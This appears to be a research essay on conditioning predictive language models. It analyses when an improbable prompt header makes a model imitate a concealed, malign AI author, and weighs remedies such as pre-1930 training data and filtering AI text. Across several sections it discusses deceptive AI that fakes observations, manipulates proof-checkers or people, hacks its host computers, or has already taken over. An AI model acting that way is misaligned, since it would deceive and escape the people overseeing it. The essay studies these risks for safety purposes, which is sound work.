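The formula m / (m + p), which gave the probability of a malign AI behind an improbable header, sets a limit on what a user can ask for. To derive it, let m be the predictor's initial probability that there is already a malign AI able to arrange any observation. Let q be the chance that this AI would arrange the header in question, and p the chance of the header appearing if no such AI exists. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the AI is responsible is

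mq / (mq + (1 − m)p)

Hubinger and colleagues set q to about 1 for an AI that can anticipate the header. If m is small, 1 − m is also nearly 1, and the formula becomes approximately m / (m + p).

If m is one in a million and the header's chance of appearing innocently, p, is one in 10,000, the probability of a malign AI is about 1%. It rises to 50% if p is one in a million, and to 99% if p is one in 100 million. To keep the risk below r, the user has to keep p above m(1 − r)/r. For a risk below 1%, p has to be more than 99 times m.

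Adding to the header cannot bring the risk below m either. If the AI can fake anything, every new observation is at least as probable with the AI as without it, so no observation is evidence that the AI is absent.

Both m and p are the predictor's probabilities, not the user's. A user might think a nuclear war is fairly likely and mention one in the header, while the predictor has learned enough about international politics to assign it a probability near zero. Hubinger and colleagues suggest first having the model output its probabilities for future events. They expect it to be much harder to get probabilities for alternative versions of the present.

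The possibility of a simulation adds a second limit. Let s be the predictor's probability that its data comes from a simulation whose operator is malign and would arrange the header. Then m + s replaces m in the formula. If s is one in 100,000, a user who accepts a 1% risk can't use a header whose chance of arising innocently is below about one in 900.

### Would a malign AI produce this header?

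The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that q is 1. Hubinger and colleagues note that if q is lower, the argument still holds but the limit falls in proportion. With q at one in 1,000, the 99% in the example above drops to 9%.

Three things suggest that q is well below 1. Some malign AIs wouldn't care about the readers of a predictor's output, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge. An AI powerful enough to fake any observation may also have more direct ways of getting what it wants. And it would have to guess the header, including the title, date and exact score, although it could improve its chances by publishing documents under thousands of likely headers.

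Adding something unguessable, such as a random 20-digit number, lowers q but doesn't change the ratio of p to q. An innocent document is just as unlikely to have that number on it, so p falls by the same factor. Price made the same argument about lottery tickets. To change the ratio, the user needs a detail that would be harder for the AI to arrange than for an honest author to have, and no such detail exists if the AI can arrange anything.

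Commenters on *Conditioning Generative Models* disagree about how much of this to believe. One argues that if we ask about a future that is very unlikely given today's world, much of its probability will come from pasts that differ from ours, including ones where a deceptive AI had already taken over. For example, the commenter thinks a world that has given up simulations is more likely to have been staged by an AI than to result from a religion that distrusts computers. Another commenter asks why this should be more probable than people happening to do something weird. The answer depends on m and q, which neither commenter estimates.

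When a header contains only a human tag and a very high score, ordinary rating errors keep p high. The limit matters when the user adds details that rule out ordinary mistakes, or asks for an event that would happen once or never, such as a full solution to the alignment problem by next year.

### Risk over many samples

A low risk per sample can add up to a high risk over many samples. If each sample has an independent 1% chance of imitating a deceptive AI, the chance that at least one of 100 samples does so is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 500 samples, the chance is over 99%.

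Whether samples are independent depends on whose uncertainty the 1% describes. If the predictor gives a deceptive AI a 1% probability, each run is a separate draw and the risk accumulates. If the predictor has already settled the question and only the user is unsure of the answer, there is a 1% chance that every sample is bad and a 99% chance that none is, however many samples the user takes.

Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the predictor gives deceptive AIs a probability of 10%, and otherwise it gives them none. A single sample then carries a 1% risk. Over 100 samples, the chance of at least one bad one is about 10%, compared with 63% if each sample carried an independent 1% risk.

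Hubinger and colleagues also consider taking several samples and using the majority answer. If three independent samples each have a 1% chance of being bad, the chance that at least two are bad is about 0.03%. If the samples are either all good or all bad, voting doesn't help. Voting also requires questions with comparable answers, and it assumes that one bad sample does no damage before the vote, though an imitated AI might, for example, try to hack the computers it runs on.

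Running samples in a chain is worse, because p falls with every result that goes into the next header. If each year of research divides p by 100, three years bring it down to one in a million. p doesn't keep falling forever, because the predictor should eventually infer that a predictor like itself wrote the research. Hubinger and colleagues don't find that reassuring, because the predictor it infers may not be safe.

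### More evidence about the author and the work

Adding observations that a mistake or a joke would rarely produce makes those explanations less likely. For the textbook with endorsements, Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding detailed technical analysis by other people, reports in reliable newspapers and cryptographically signed endorsements from researchers. *Conditioning Generative Models* adds 132 proofs of known theorems to the prompt about Alice, which makes it unlikely that she is merely overconfident. In a later version, written to ask for more than known human ability, Alice has solved 47 open problems, and three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions.

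Suppose the user adds an expert review and an interview about how the author wrote the proof. Like extra "human" entries, these additions change how often errors fit the header, but not how common concealment is. One in 10,000 overrated human documents and one in 1,000 accidentally mislabelled documents would have both the review and the interview, compared with 90% of documents by exceptional humans and 90% of those by concealed AI authors. About 15 of the 812 documents remain. The probability of an exceptional human author rises from 1% to 42%, and that of a concealed AI author from 1% to 57%.

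So the user gets a much better chance of the desired author and an even larger chance of the most dangerous one. The added details also lower p. *Conditioning Generative Models* notes that Alice could have taken over the world and manipulated the checkers, and suggests having her write out some of the proofs for the user to check. This would show her ability but not her motives.

A related idea is to accept only proofs that a program can check. This doesn't change the probability of any explanation, but it is meant to leave a malign AI no room to do harm if it is the author. Hubinger and colleagues doubt it would work, because we can't formally verify most of what we want from a powerful AI, and the checking system may have weaknesses, especially if people read the output. It still seems useful for someone who only wants to know whether a conjecture is true.

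### Dates and disasters

An earlier date lowers the AI share of documents, and it also lowers m, because fewer powerful AI systems could have existed then. But if the predictor's training data extends past that date, the header may contradict what it has learned. A model trained on data up to 2022 has plenty of evidence that there was no nuclear war in 2020. Given a header that describes one, it might imagine an alternative history, as the user wants, but it might also infer that the document is fiction or that a deceptive AI manipulated the past.

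Recent models have trouble ignoring later information. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a paper about temporal contamination in language models, cites a finding that instructing a model to ignore what it knows still leaves a 52% gap to true ignorance. It also reports that no modern model passed the first stage of a test of economic forecasts with fake dates. These results concern forecasting, but a model that can't ignore later economic events probably can't ignore the existence of AI authors either.

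A date in the very near future leaves less time for anyone to build a dangerous AI, but it lowers p as well.

Instead of changing the date, the user can describe a world in which AI has stalled. Hubinger and colleagues mention natural disasters that destroy chip factories, a catastrophic solar flare, and a nuclear war that leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. *Conditioning Generative Models* goes further and describes a ban on research into more capable AI that starts in 2000 and lasts 2,000 years, during which people work on alignment and finally write a textbook.

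These conditions lower the chance that someone builds a malign AI later. They can't lower the chance that one already exists, and they make an innocent explanation less probable. Suppose p, the chance of a request coming true innocently, is one in 1,000 and m is one in a million. The risk from an existing AI is then 0.1%. If the user adds a disaster that also has a one in 1,000 chance, p falls to one in a million and that risk rises to 50%. A 2,000-year ban is presumably far less probable than the disaster.

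### Training only on old text

A developer can avoid the conflict between the date and later knowledge by leaving all later text out of training. The AI share then falls close to zero, and m falls to whatever the old text makes plausible. The human tag becomes almost redundant, as in the chess example from 1990.

Several such models now exist. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright had expired on works up to then.

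Keeping later text out of the collection was difficult because files can have the wrong date, and old books can have modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues used a program to filter out anachronistic phrases, but talkie still picked up some facts about the Second World War and the United Nations. AI-based transcription software reads old print more accurately than older software but sometimes inserts modern facts. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a classical Chinese model with a knowledge cutoff, reports using a language model to sort the books by date, so that cutoff also depends partly on an AI's judgment.

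The larger leak came after pretraining. To teach talkie to follow instructions, Levine and colleagues first trained it on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers, and finally trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After the judging stage, a smaller version wrote in bulleted lists, a habit it is very unlikely to have learned from etiquette manuals. In the tests reported in *Chronologic*, every model showed at least some of a style that language models share. The untuned model would be the better choice for someone trying to avoid AI authors.

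Such a model can be tuned without AI-written answers. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters whose training answers came directly from historical documents. TypewriterLM performed about as well as historical models made with modern AI help.

The main objection is the loss of ability. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on modern web text, with the same design and amount of computation, and talkie did worse on average. Removing questions about things nobody could have known in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Poor scans account for part of the rest. In separate tests, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and numeracy. It beat GPT-4o at writing passages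 to fit a historical context in *Chronologic*, though recent reasoning models were much stronger overall.

Even so, talkie is not a candidate for proving open conjectures, and it has no information about the last century of mathematics. A 2021 cutoff would probably be a better compromise, because it would exclude most AI text and leave far more to learn from. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building large datasets from existing text early, so that the datasets stay useful for years.

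They also worry that a model could infer from its own existence that the world after its cutoff contains AI, and treat that as a fixed fact in all its predictions. Talkie doesn't seem close to this. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes Duvenaud as saying that, as far as the team can tell, such models aren't yet smart enough to work out their own cutoff date.

### Removing AI text from newer data

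Filtering out AI documents keeps recent human work in the data. It also lowers the chance that an AI document ends up tagged as human, whatever share of all documents AI writes. In the original worked example, if the quality scores are accurate, a filter that caught 99% of AI documents would raise the probability that a document above quality 6 has a human author from 6% to 87%. If the filter caught only half of the concealed AI documents, that probability would be 55%.

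Hubinger and colleagues hope for something stronger, a model that learns never to predict an AI author. They point out that even a few AI-written documents in the training data would contradict that rule. Those documents matter less for a calibrated predictor, because authors who are rare in the training data stay rare in its output. Their more serious objections are that we don't know how to control which rule a network learns, and that a malign AI could manipulate people into writing its text.

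*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) suggests that the last stage of training needs as much attention as the first. It measured how likely models are to continue the phrase "As an AI language model, I don't have" with words about inner experience. After pretraining, that probability was close to zero, even in a model whose data included the phrase. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, raised it about 200-fold. A stock phrase is only a small part of an AI author's character, but talkie's lists support the same conclusion. Tuning a model on a chatbot's answers may undo much of the work of cleaning its pretraining data.

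### Worlds in which AI is aligned

The user can instead accept that the predictor will attribute the text to an AI, and try to make a benign AI author more likely. The header might include news that all the major developers have adopted a particular safe method, or that they cooperate and inspect each other's systems far more than they do now. This changes the probability that an AI author is malign without changing the probability that the author is an AI.

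Someone still has to know which method to name, and anyone who does might as well use it directly. Hubinger and colleagues reply that a header can describe a degree of cooperation that nobody can arrange in reality. It could also include announcements that a technique works, with few details. If the predictor gives the technique some chance of working, the announcements should raise that estimate. If it gives the technique no chance, the same announcements become evidence of mistakes or manipulation. Like every other addition, they also lower p. Hubinger and colleagues therefore see this approach mainly as a backstop for cases where the predictor still predicts an AI author despite the other precautions.

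Developers can do something similar in training, for example with the documents about well-behaved AI that Tice and colleagues used. These don't lower p because they add nothing to the header. But a hidden author might not improve as much as an open one.

### Asking for no more than the model can do

Requesting higher quality than a model can produce doesn't improve the output, but it makes the model more likely to imitate an AI. In the worked example, suppose a model can write proofs up to a quality of 4.5. If a user requests a proof above 4.5, the probability of a human author is 54%. It falls to 6% if the user requests one above 6.

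This remedy changes p and the weight of the AI tail, because a more modest document is easier to explain innocently. Hubinger and colleagues suggest writing a list of headers that become steadily less probable, measuring output quality for each, and stopping when quality no longer improves. This requires reliable measurements, which are hard to get where raters make mistakes. Quality might also level off because the predictor has switched to predicting fiction rather than reached the limit of its ability. The last few headers already carry some of the risk the user is trying to avoid.

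The user could make a smaller but still useful request by asking for research on how to condition predictors safely instead of a solution to alignment. People are more likely to produce that research by themselves, and Hubinger and colleagues think it is probably a better place to start. The user would still need a reason to believe that the answer imitates a human, and the imitated researchers might conclude that they don't know how to condition predictors safely.

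A user who needs work beyond the "max human" limit can't ask for less, so developers would need a method other than conditioning.
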